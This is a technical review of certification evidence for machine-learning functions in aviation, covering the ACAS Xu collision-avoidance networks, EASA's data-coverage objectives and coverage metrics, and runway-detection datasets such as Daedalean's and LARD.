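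A fast tool called DeepPoly checks the boxes first. It overestimates the range of possible outputs, so it can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. Two slower tools, Reluplex and Planet, then check the boxes that DeepPoly leaves undecided. For the three sets of networks tested, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the slower tools took between 48 and 63 hours.

Kaakai and colleagues would class these as nominal inputs on which the model is known to perform badly, to be handled by detecting them and switching away from the model. In effect, the engineers remove these inputs from the model's envelope after training but leave the constituent's envelope unchanged. Kaakai and colleagues cite this work as one of the applications in which practitioners are trying out their approach.

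The verification covers only part of the envelope. The pilot's own aircraft always flies at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414, and the two have already lost vertical separation. These restrictions leave 304,000 boxes, compared with about 36.8 billion in the full input space. If the time grew in proportion to the number of boxes, the second stage would take more than 600 years for the full space on the same equipment. The guarantee does not extend to other speeds, though Damour and colleagues argue that their chosen speeds are the worst case "most of the time", which is a reasonable simplification for a study.

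They also wrote a 120-element assurance case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence. In it, they used the table's decisions as the reference for correct behaviour. One doubt they recorded was that agreement with a standardised table may not be enough to show that the system conforms, so they compared the hybrid design with the original tables in simulated encounters.

### What followed the hybrid design

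Later work developed both the certification argument and the design. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) based its certification argument on the SAE International and EUROCAE work that is to produce ARP6983/ED-324. In slides from November 2023, Pagetti, one of the designers, listed formal verification, the hybrid architecture and its implementation as continuing work.

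The safety nets that Christensen and colleagues built for HCAS and VCAS are the first that other researchers can download and reproduce. In the final version, the networks match the table at 99.65 per cent of grid points for HCAS and 97.77 per cent for VCAS. For VCAS, the remainder is roughly 800,000 states, and storing them takes up 99.4 per cent of the combined system's 223 mebibytes. Christensen and colleagues point out that even their worst network could be certified, because the stored answers correct all its errors. By the same reasoning, a useless network would pass if the whole table were stored as its fallback.

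Christensen and colleagues' guarantee is also narrower in one respect than that of the 2021 design, because it covers only the grid points, while Damour and colleagues verified whole boxes, including the values between grid points. In use, the system rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point. HCAS has 41 grid values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding could shift the position of an intruder 20,000 feet away by nearly 1,600 feet sideways.

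The hazard assessment could be another obstacle. Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong ACAS X advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will not apply to a network above level C, so developers could use the standard only if the safety assessment accepts the safety net as a reason to assign the network a lower level.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) question whether the network is worth keeping. They compared five networks from earlier research with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states that need a turn. Some of the disagreement could come from differences between table versions, because the networks date from early prototypes. But Damour and colleagues also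 found that their networks became less accurate as the aircraft got closer. The fallback may therefore be needed most in the encounters where a wrong advisory is most dangerous.

Boniol and colleagues replaced the networks with binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests that store repeated patterns only once. The diagrams reproduce every decision in the five tables exactly and reduce each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. They store only the chosen advisory, not the penalties behind it, so they cannot handle encounters with several intruders, where ACAS Xu has to combine penalties.

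Because the diagrams are exact, the team could also use them to check the tables. Four of the ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed and checked on some of the networks fail on at least one table. A safety net cannot settle this mismatch between table and property, because it only makes the network agree with the table. Engineers would have to decide which of the two better expresses the intent.

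### Moving the problem to the switch

In the ACAS Xu design, the network and the safety net follow the same table, so switching between them is not a problem. The take-off function has no such common reference. Its network learned control settings from recordings, and the conventional software would compute them differently, so the settings could jump when control passes from one to the other at zero feet. Small errors in the measured altitude could also make the constituent switch back and forth. Designers can prevent this by using a higher altitude for switching to the network than for switching back, but they would then have to show that both the network and the conventional software work between those two altitudes.

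The switch also depends on the altitude measurement, so a units error would affect both the switch and the model. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking such inliers against an independent source, which here could be satellite navigation.

Even with a perfect altimeter, a limit at zero feet would not keep these take-offs outside the model's envelope. An aircraft that leaves a runway at −200 feet and climbs at 2,000 feet per minute reaches zero feet six seconds after lift-off, and the model is used from then on. If all the training data came from airports at or above sea level, every aircraft at zero feet in those data was still on a runway, whereas this one is already 200 feet above the ground. Its altitude and speed are inside the envelope, but height above the ground is a parameter missing from the envelope, so the input is novelty data. Narrowing the envelope would replace a mismatch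 that a simple altitude check could detect with one that the check would miss.

The engineers could avoid this by switching according to the height of the departure runway instead. The conventional software would then handle the entire take-off from any airport below sea level, including the climb to 15,000 feet. But such software could probably handle take-offs from other airports too, so the manufacturer would have to explain why it needed the network. A function that finds a runway in a camera image is easier to justify, because engineers cannot easily write a conventional version. For the same reason, its fallback would probably have to be the pilot or a radio landing aid.

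## Whether data can be shown to cover the envelope

An envelope written from the intended operation is a useful standard for training data only if engineers can check whether the data meet it. If nobody can show that recordings fill an envelope running to Mach 0.5 and down to 1,300 feet below sea level, a regulator has a precise envelope but no assurance that the take-off function works throughout it. An envelope drawn around the recordings avoids most of this problem because it ends where they do. The case for starting from intent therefore depends on how much coverage engineers can prove.

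### What EASA asks applicants to show

EASA deals with coverage mainly in two objectives of its *Concept Paper*. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the ODD and the training, validation and test data were appropriate. Among other things, EASA expects the applicant to verify "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", to the necessary level of completeness and representativeness. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. EASA expects this verification to include an evaluation of performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" and tests across the whole ODD of the model's stability, meaning its ability to cope with small disturbances in the input. Under a further objective, IMP-12, EASA expects the same coverage of parameter pairs once engineers have built the model into the constituent.

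Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, take EASA to require proof that no critical gap exists anywhere in the ODD. EASA's text is less strict, because it does not specify the level of completeness needed and, for performance, covers only pairs of parameters. "All pairs" could mean examining every two parameters together or testing every combination of values for each pair. Software testers mean the second by "pairwise coverage".

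This wording comes from Issue 02 of the concept paper, which is still the latest finished issue. In slides about the first proposal for the rules that will follow it, EASA marked some of the paper's ethics objectives as kept and moved others to different headings. The coverage objectives may change too. Researchers still work from Issue 02, and in August 2026 *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* mapped its method to that issue's objectives.

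### Cells and pairs

One way to check completeness, which EASA gives as an example, is to divide the envelope into cells and count the data points in each. Engineers split every parameter's range into bins, and a cell is one choice of bin for each parameter. Ten parameters with five bins each make

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625 \text{ cells.}$$

Pairwise coverage considers only two parameters at a time. Ten parameters form 45 pairs and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, so there are only

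$$45 \times 25 = 1{,}125 \text{ combinations.}$$

A single test sets all ten parameters and so covers 45 of these combinations at once. A standard statistical design covers all 1,125 with 50 tests. Filling every cell would take a simulator running one test a second at least 113 days. The HCAS ODD that Werner and Christensen wrote has 18 parameters. With five bins for each, the same simulator would need about 120,000 years to fill every cell, but the number of pairwise combinations would rise only to 3,825.

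Recorded flights fill cells far more slowly, because engineers cannot choose which cell the next flight will fall in. Even if each flight fell in one of the ten-parameter cells at random, with every cell equally likely, reaching them all would take about 163 million flights on average. Airlines worldwide make roughly 40 million flights a year. Real flights are also concentrated in ordinary conditions, so the true number would be much higher.

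Pairwise coverage takes few tests because it leaves so much untested. With ten parameters, fifty tests reach at most one cell in 195,000 and at most 6,000 of the 15,000 possible combinations of three parameter values.

For example, a heavy aircraft, a high airport and a hot day each lengthen the take-off run, and pilots take particular care when all three coincide. A test set could contain a heavy aircraft at a high airport on a cold day, a heavy aircraft at sea level on a hot day, and a light aircraft at a high airport on a hot day. All three pairs of conditions would count as covered, although no test combined all three conditions. Engineers who know the physics would add the missing test. They are less protected against interactions that the network has learned from its data and that have no physical cause, because nobody knows which three parameters to combine.

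Filling every cell would not remove all doubt either. If the model fails in a region that spans a tenth of a cell's width along each of two parameters, one randomly placed test in that cell has a 1 per cent chance of finding the failure. Narrower bins help, but doubling the number of bins for each of ten parameters multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

### Conditions that a faithful sample misses

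Counting cells tests completeness, which can conflict with representativeness, as in the example of landings in low sun on a wet runway. If a condition occurs on one flight in 10,000, even a random sample of 10,000 flights contains no example of it with a probability of

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

Engineers would need about 30,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of recording the condition at least once, and one example is very little evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model's error rate in this condition is below 1 per cent, they would need about 300 examples without a single error. Collecting that many would take about three million flights if the condition were as frequent in the sample as in operation.

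The practical alternative is to find or simulate 300 examples of the condition and add them to the 10,000 flights. The condition then makes up 2.9 per cent of the data instead of 0.01 per cent. If the model is wrong in 10 per cent of these cases and 0.1 per cent of all others, the extra examples raise the measured error to 0.39 per cent, almost four times the average error of 0.10 per cent in service.

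Engineers can correct the average by measuring the error separately in each condition and weighting the results:

$$\text{error in service} = \sum_s p_s e_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of real flights in condition $s$ and $e_s$ is the model's error rate there. If the traffic records that supply the true shares understate a dangerous condition, so will the weighted average.

For many purposes, engineers want this distortion. A model that always failed in the rare condition would raise the average error by only about 0.01 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a test on ordinary flights. But across a fleet making a million flights a year, it would be wrong on about 100 of them. If a wrong output on those flights could cause an accident, the average error would be the wrong measure to use.

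Enriched training data may also help the model learn the rare condition. However, the MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) describes two attempts to reduce the effect of unbalanced data on a network for ACAS Xu, and neither clearly improved the network's performance on unseen data.

Separate datasets can resolve most of the conflict. Engineers can train on enriched data and keep two test sets, one sampled faithfully to estimate the error in service and one filled cell by cell to find where the model fails. EASA's text does not set out this arrangement. It asks applicants to pay attention to both completeness and representativeness in each of the training, validation and test sets, though a finite dataset often cannot satisfy both. But it also says the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the flight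 envelope. Applicants could reasonably report results for the real and synthetic parts separately.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Engineers might hope to avoid counting cells altogether by proving a limit on the model's error. EASA asks for such limits, called generalisation bounds, in objective LM-04, and gives a classical one as an example:

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

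Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how complicated the family of models is, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. With $d = 10{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.23, so the error in use could be 23 percentage points above the error in training. A bound that loose is useless for certification. EASA concedes that bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. The MLEAP consortium obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks.

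An error bound calculated from test results does not depend on the model's size. With 10,000 independent test cases, a standard bound puts the error in use within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error, at 95 per cent confidence. But it limits only the average error over the distribution that supplied the test cases. The model's average error could stay within the bound even if the model failed on every flight in a condition that occurs on one flight in 10,000, so a bound cannot replace evidence that the tests covered the whole envelope.

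### The first attempts to measure coverage

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried both kinds of check in their 2023 ForMuLA report (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), on a model that predicts a component's remaining useful life. To test completeness, they proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contained enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA and Collins demonstrated this only on a grid of mission patterns against operating environments, judged the result by eye, and did not specify how fine the subspaces should be.

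The report also recommended Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are samples and takes one sample from each slice. This spreads the data evenly along each parameter but leaves most combinations of slices empty. For example, ten samples of two parameters fill only ten of the 100 combinations.

To assess representativeness, ForMuLA compared the time flights spent in each flight regime with the bell-shaped distributions that the ODD prescribed, using goodness-of-fit tests. These check whether chance alone could explain the difference between the data and the target. *Coverage-Driven Verification* notes that ForMuLA reported two weaknesses in this approach. A test could reject data that visibly matched the target, and small or empty bins made the results unreliable.

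The MLEAP project, which EASA says ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1.475 million, looked at many more methods. The consortium drew on over 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then larger ones, and finally aviation data, including ACAS Xu and photographs of aircraft damage.

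Principal component analysis projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so engineers can look for clusters and empty areas. Another method uses entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, to flag regions so complex that the dataset probably has too few examples of them. A third compares training and test data sample by sample. These methods can hint at whether the data cover the envelope, but they can't prove it. For example, a two-dimensional projection can hide a hole in ten-dimensional data because points in front of the hole or behind it land where it would appear.

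No method the consortium tested could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors, and none was sufficient alone. All needed careful interpretation by experts. EASA adopted this conclusion in Issue 02, under which applicants must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement. For functions with a few numerical inputs, the 2026 studies have replaced much of the visual inspection with explicit measures.

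### Counting the cells of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues tested completeness on VCAS. Their method first combines related parameters where possible, which VCAS did not need because it has only five. Engineers then work out which parameters depend on one another, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the rest into cells. Coverage is full only if every cell contains at least one data point.

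The VCAS cells come from 100 bins for the difference in altitude, 32 for the vertical speed of each aircraft, 60 for the seconds until closest approach and nine for the previous advisory:

$$100 \times 32 \times 32 \times 60 \times 9 = 55{,}296{,}000.$$

The team reduced this number in two stages and compared the cells with 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations:

| Cells counted | Total | Containing data | Coverage |
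|---|---|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Intruder's vertical speed fixed, previous advisory ignored | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Impossible and harmless combinations removed | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The team had not designed the simulations to fill the ODD, so the low coverage does not count against the method. Almost two million rows reached only 6,455 cells, which shows that the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage. The team then removed more than two-thirds of those cells as impossible or harmless combinations.

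Stefani and colleagues emphasise the last reduction, of about 60 per cent, and say that it preserves every combination relevant to safety. One of the two rules behind it is well founded. VCAS aircraft climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so with 10 seconds left the pilot's own aircraft can change altitude by at most about 530 feet. An aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below a level intruder therefore cannot come within 100 feet of it vertically in time, whatever the network advises. This rule alone would remove only about 20 per cent of the cells.

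The other rule removes every encounter in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. But they will keep moving apart only if the network's advice is right. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below an intruder and descending, 10 seconds before the two meet. If the network wrongly told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft could reach the intruder's altitude just as they met. Engineers need to test the network in such encounters, but a list of uncovered cells that leaves them out would not prompt anyone to do so.

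The earlier reduction to 192,000 cells is much larger, and it depends on the purpose of the tests. Unlike the intruders in the team's simulations, those in service climb and descend, so the evidence would have to cover the vertical speeds that were removed. The previous advisory also affects what VCAS advises next, so testing an encounter with one previous advisory provides little evidence about the other eight.

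Stefani and colleagues state that a covered cell shows only that a test took place there, not that the model's output was correct. They compare this with conventional software testing, where a test can run a faulty line of code without producing a visible error. They point out that inputs spread evenly over the ODD may not be spread evenly in the network's internal representation. They describe the VCAS study as a proof of concept and leave larger envelopes to future work.

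### Comparing the proportions with a target

*Coverage-Driven Verification*, by the same team, examines representativeness using simulations of VCAS and HCAS. Engineers choose a target distribution for each parameter, basing it on real-world data if they have any, and otherwise on reference simulations, a physical argument or expert knowledge, in that order of preference. They document the choice and measure how far their dataset is from the target.

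The chi-squared test, one of the tests ForMuLA used, failed at this task. Its statistic grows with the number of samples, so a large dataset fails because of trivial differences. If a parameter should fall in the upper half of its range 50 per cent of the time and does so 50.1 per cent of the time, the test would reject a dataset of 1.97 million samples. The test also assumes that samples are independent, but many of the team's samples are successive moments in the same encounter.

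The team replaced it with two measures of how large the difference is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the target share of bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share in the data. It is zero for a perfect match and rises sharply when the data lack something the target calls for. The other measure, Cramér's V, is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of samples. The team rated $D$ below 0.05 and $V$ below 0.10 as excellent, and $D$ of at least 0.50 or $V$ of at least 0.40 as a fail. These limits are its own proposals and not EASA's. Some of the results were:

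| Parameter | Bins containing data | $D$ | Published $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| VCAS: difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.168 |
| VCAS: own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.236 |
| HCAS: distance | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| HCAS: direction of the intruder | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.278 |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.556 |

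The altitude data fill nearly 90 per cent of their bins but still fail on $D$. Most of the simulated encounters involved aircraft within 500 feet of each other vertically, whereas the target distribution extended across 2,800 feet in both directions. That target was an assumption, and the team accepts that it was probably too broad, because real encounters also cluster at small differences in altitude. The failure may therefore be due more to the target than to the data.

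Another reason to treat the values of $V$ with caution is that they do not fit the printed formula. For the time to closest approach, a $V$ of 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows give a chi-squared statistic of about 3 at most. With 100 bins, the test rejects only above about 123, yet the team reports a rejection. Most of the values would make sense if the team had also divided the statistic by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins less one), and its discussion does mention doing so. If it did, the printed formula would give about 1.67 for the difference in altitude, which would change that parameter's rating from good to fail and make the two measures agree on it.

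Neither measure is good at detecting that a rare condition is missing. If the condition that occurs once in 10,000 flights had its own bin and the dataset contained no example of it, $D$ would be about 0.0004 and $V$ about 0.01, both excellent. The team's criterion would still catch the gap, because it requires every bin to contain data before either measure counts, but this works only if someone has given the condition a bin. With the 300 extra examples, $D$ would be 0.03, still excellent, but $V$ would be 2.9, a clear fail. A test set would therefore fail the criterion even if engineers had good reasons to enrich it, which is another reason to keep a separate faithful sample.

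The study also examines each parameter alone. Two parameters can both match their targets perfectly while always rising and falling together. If each were divided into 100 bins, 99 per cent of the pairs would then be empty. The team checks combinations for completeness only after the proportions are right, because adding data to correct the proportions also changes which combinations are present. But adding data for missing combinations changes the proportions too. With a single dataset, engineers could have to repeat the two checks many times, and they might never satisfy both if some required combinations are extremely rare in service.

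### Where the missing data can come from

For collision avoidance, engineers can fill gaps in the data by simulating new encounters. Stefani and colleagues' method lists the empty cells, 74,415 of them for VCAS. Each encounter can pass through up to 60 cells as the time to closest approach decreases, so about 1,240 well-chosen encounters could in principle cover them all. The lookup table supplies the correct advisory for every encounter. EASA also makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more computationally demanding calculation, and allows their test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity model.

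Engineers cannot fill every empty cell with recorded flight data. The empty cells for the take-off function might include a heavy aircraft with a failed engine on an icy runway at a high airport. No airline will fly that take-off to complete a dataset, and a manufacturer could fly only a few of the less dangerous cases. A simulator can fill the remaining cells, but the coverage figure then depends on how accurate the simulator is in conditions where engineers have few real flights to check it against.

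Where neither flights nor a credible simulator can provide data for a cell, engineers could exclude it from the model's envelope and have another part of the constituent handle it, as the layer-by-layer view suggests. An envelope derived from records would exclude the cell from the start, but engineers who began with the intended operation would know what they had excluded and could tell the airlines.

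### What result would settle the dispute

The published studies do not show whether coverage predicts safety, because they measure where the data lie and not whether the model fails more often where data are missing. Collision avoidance could be used to test this, because the DLR researchers have a complete map of the roughly 800,000 grid points at which their VCAS networks disagree with the table. A second team, without access to that map, could build test sets with full coverage of pairs, of groups of three and of whole cells, along with random test sets of the same sizes. Comparing each set with the map would show how many separate regions of error it found. Finding a single error would prove little, since 50 random grid points would include at least one about two-thirds of the time.

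If the pairwise sets revealed nearly all the regions and the random sets did not, that would be solid evidence for EASA's demand for pairs. If the pairwise sets missed many regions that groups of three revealed, the demand would be too weak.

That would settle the matter only for functions that can be checked against a table. For the take-off function, engineers could define an envelope of ten or more parameters from the intended operation, fix the bins before looking at any data, and fill the required cells with recordings and simulation. They would then predict the model's error rate in the cells filled only by simulation, and compare it with the error rate on several hundred real flights withheld from the developers of both the model and the simulator. If the predictions held, engineers could defend an envelope wider than the recorded flights. If the model failed much more often than predicted,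 simulation would not justify the wider envelope, and it would be safer to keep the envelope close to the recorded flights.

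## Vision functions, whose operating conditions cannot be fully listed

Engineers can measure coverage only against a list of parameters, and all three views on the envelope assume such a list exists. For a function that finds the runway in a camera image during the approach, the list can only be partial. Two approaches can match in distance, glide angle, light and weather and still produce quite different images if one runway has fresh paint and the other has worn markings and a motorway beside it.

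### What engineers can list

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing guidance system for light aircraft that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and flew in a joint project with the FAA. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection; Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) and its successor, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), are open datasets that set similar envelopes for airliners.

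| | Daedalean | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 280 to 6,000 m (0.15 to 3.2 nautical miles) |
| Vertical angle | 2.5° to 8° | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle | Up to 5° | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Roll | Up to 30° | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
| Light and weather | Sun above 5°, visibility over 4 km | Clear daylight | Clear daylight |
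| Runway | Hard surface, clearly visible markings | Stripes at the threshold, no other runway to land on | Stripes at the threshold, other runways allowed |

The projects measure distances and angles from slightly different points, so the limits are only roughly comparable. Even so, an approach at 7 degrees is inside Daedalean's envelope and outside the other two.

EASA and Daedalean made a similar list for a system that spots other aircraft in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The list limits the system's pitch to ±30 degrees and its roll to ±60 degrees, and allows its use only from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. It has no parameter for the background behind the other aircraft, although a white aeroplane is much harder to see against cloud than against forest.

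These lists mostly describe where the camera is and how much light it has. The detail the camera can make out varies greatly within those limits. With the settings in LARD 2.0's sample file (1,024 pixels across a 60-degree view), a runway 45 metres wide appears about 7 pixels wide from 6,000 metres and about 140 pixels wide from 280 metres. At the far limit, the stripes that every LARD runway must have are each less than a pixel wide, so a network has to rely on the runway's outline and surroundings. A nearby road therefore probably matters more than worn paint at that distance, though the paint matters more close in.

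### What the list leaves out

Daedalean's envelope requires a "fairly maintained" runway with clearly visible markings, but gives no numerical threshold for either condition. The project did set numerical limits on the image itself, including a brightness between 30 and 140, a contrast between 25 and 95, and a sharpness above 4.5. These limits don't measure the condition of the objects in the image, so an image of a badly worn runway could meet all three.

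Some features are hard to list because nobody thinks of them beforehand. While Daedalean's aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river because two bridges across it looked like the ends of a runway. Adding rivers with two bridges to the list of exclusions would not help with the next such coincidence. Wet runways are difficult for a different reason. Engineers can specify rain and the sun's position, but the reflections also depend on where the puddles are.

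The camera is also part of the operating conditions. As the light faded during the second test flight, the FAA's pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. The camera had a fixed aperture and exposed each image for at most 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the pilots' view. A limit on the sun's height is therefore valid only for a particular camera and its settings. The camera's mounting position also matters. In LARD's real photographs, mostly from cockpit cameras, the runway tends to be nearer the bottom right of the image than in the synthetic ones.

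*MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), the executive summary of the EU project's final report, distinguishes image changes at several levels, from single pixels through objects to whole scenes. Engineers can specify and test pixel changes such as noise or blur quite easily, but they have no scale on which to set a limit for unfamiliar scenes.

Engineers cannot draw an envelope around the recorded images, as the DLR method does with flight states, because the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show similar conditions. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million values, and tilting the camera slightly changes many of them while the runway stays the same.

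### Labels as requirements

The network learns what counts as a runway from labels. At Daedalean, the development team wrote the annotation rules and a separate team marked the runways by hand. Each image took about 20 seconds, which works out to about 1,100 hours for the project's 200,000 real images. The developers then inspected a random sample from each batch and accepted or rejected the whole batch.

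Written requirements settle how to label some images. Daedalean's system must not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a runway, so the annotators should leave those unmarked. But the rules might not mention runways where the landing area begins 300 metres after the start of the paving. Some annotators might then mark the start of the paving as the near end, and others the start of the landing area. Daedalean's network learns to predict the average of the labels for similar images, so it would place the near end at a point between the two that nobody intended.

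If all the annotators chose the start of the paving, the labels would be consistent and the mistake harder to find. The network could guide aircraft to land 300 metres short, and tests against the same labels would not reveal the error. The annotators would have set the requirement without anyone approving it. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about systematic labelling errors for this reason, and recommend comparing labels with independent sources such as satellite-navigation tracks. Engineers could also give the same difficult images to several annotators and treat every disagreement as a question about the requirement.

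Developers must also choose the form of the label. LARD marks a runway by its four corners, which annotators can find in any photograph without knowing anything about the camera. Daedalean rejected corners because trees or weather can hide them, and because a small error in one corner can cause a large error in the estimated altitude. Its network instead predicts six quantities, including the point on the horizon where the runway's edges would meet and the angle between those edges. LARD avoids hidden corners by leaving out any image in which something blocks the runway. This makes the labels reliable, but it also excludes runways partly hidden by trees from the envelope because they were awkward to label.

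LARD 2.0 calculates its labels from the positions of the camera and the runway corners. The open database that supplied the corners was often wrong by a few metres, and map providers place the same runway in slightly different positions. Bougacha and colleagues therefore labelled the threshold stripes by hand in 500 overhead images and trained a network to find them in the rest. They combined the network's output with the camera's position to locate the corners for each source of images. If the network misplaces a corner, the error affects all the images of that approach from that source, which can number up to 30.

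### When a second runway is the right answer

At an airport with parallel runways, "find the runway" is ambiguous. Daedalean leaves the choice to the pilot or another system. In LARD 2.0, a runway counts as a correct answer if the aircraft is inside that runway's own approach cone, which extends 3 degrees to each side of its centreline. Suppose an aircraft is lined up with one runway and a second runs parallel to it 200 metres away. The aircraft is inside the second runway's cone only while its distance from the threshold is more than

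$$\frac{200\ \text{m}}{\tan 3^\circ} \approx 3{,}800\ \text{m}.$$

Nearer than that, detecting the second runway counts as an error under the strict rule, even though the runway is now larger and clearer in the image. Bougacha and colleagues add a margin, called the Extended ODD, which includes runways with some parameter outside its normal range but within twice the limit. In the example, the second runway stays in the margin until about 1,900 metres.

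The team trained two copies of the same detector, one to find only the runways inside the envelope and the other to find those in the margin as well. It scored both on airports that were not in their training data. The score below is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses runways or reports false ones. A detection counts if its box's overlap with the labelled box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

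| Runways labelled for training | Margin runways count as false alarms | Detector must find margin runways | Margin runways are optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope only | 0.967 | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Inside the envelope and in the margin | 0.870 | 0.967 | 0.969 |

Each detector scores best, or nearly best, under a rule that matches its training, and the second loses almost ten points under the strict rule. Bougacha and colleagues conclude that the wider training slightly reduces precision inside the envelope. Most of this loss appears to come from the scoring rule, because the two detectors score almost equally in the last column, where reporting a margin runway is neither required nor penalised. Engineers would have to decide from the functional intent whether reporting a neighbouring runway at 3,700 metres is useful or dangerous.

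In the same experiment, the detector found 95 per cent of the margin runways in the test images when its training targets included such runways, and 57 per cent when they did not. This gives some support to the exception that Kaakai and colleagues allow, in which training data may cross the envelope's boundary because engineers give the model a slightly larger envelope than the system needs.

### Runways the model has not seen

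Daedalean collected its real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States and added 30,000 synthetic ones. Its camera took six images per second, so a 90-second approach produced 540 images. If the team labelled every image, 200,000 images cover only about 370 approaches, and consecutive images are nearly identical.

The project's validation results show how much this matters. They give the error in one of the six quantities, the distance in the image from the runway's vanishing point to its near end. The last column gives the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network predicted. That share should be about 68 per cent.

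| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back real images, many from training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Held-back synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

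The median error is about 11 times larger on unseen runways than on held-back images that resemble the training data. The network's estimates of its own error are also too low on unseen runways. An engineer who had split the images at random would have seen only the first row. These are example figures from partway through training, and the project never collected a final test set, so they are weak evidence of what a finished product could do. They are better evidence that engineers should hold back whole runways rather than individual images.

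The flight tests in Florida in March 2021 were more encouraging. The system worked on two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not select the right one, so it gave no guidance. On the second flight, it performed well on all its approaches to another unfamiliar runway at the same airport, despite glare from a low sun. It slightly underestimated the distance because the onboard database contained the wrong runway width, an error that better images would not have corrected.

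LARD expanded the range of airports. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports, and its test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports. Ducoffe and colleagues limited the number of images per runway to a few hundred because thousands would be too alike. LARD 2.0 has around 110,000 images of about 980 runways at 260 airports, though it apparently counts each landing direction as a separate runway. It has at most 30 images of each runway from each source.

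Bougacha and colleagues used half the airports for training and half for testing, so the scores of up to 0.97 are for unseen airports. On a stricter measure that also rewards close-fitting boxes, the first detector scores 0.70 instead of 0.97. It usually finds the runway but often draws the box loosely, and a later stage would have to correct this before the system could calculate the aircraft's position. The scores also come from synthetic images in clear weather, at busy airports chosen partly because their satellite pictures were good. They cannot be compared directly with Daedalean's errors, which concern the later step of measuring a runway the system has already found.

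### What synthetic images add

Synthetic images are quick to produce and label. LARD 2.0's generators took between 15 and 40 hours to produce a full set, and the labelling took a few minutes. Engineers can also choose the camera's position exactly, include approaches too dangerous to fly, and obtain labels without human error.

So far, LARD 2.0 has used this freedom to add airports and camera positions. Its images show only clear weather because some of its five sources cannot produce anything else, though its two flight simulators can also show cloud and darkness. The team plans to add those conditions later.

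Data cleaning can also remove difficult conditions. Bougacha and colleagues discarded images with badly degraded or missing runway markings, because these were usually faults in the satellite pictures. A reviewer might not be able to tell such faults from paint that is really worn. The dataset may therefore have fewer worn markings than pilots meet in service, even though its written envelope does not exclude them.

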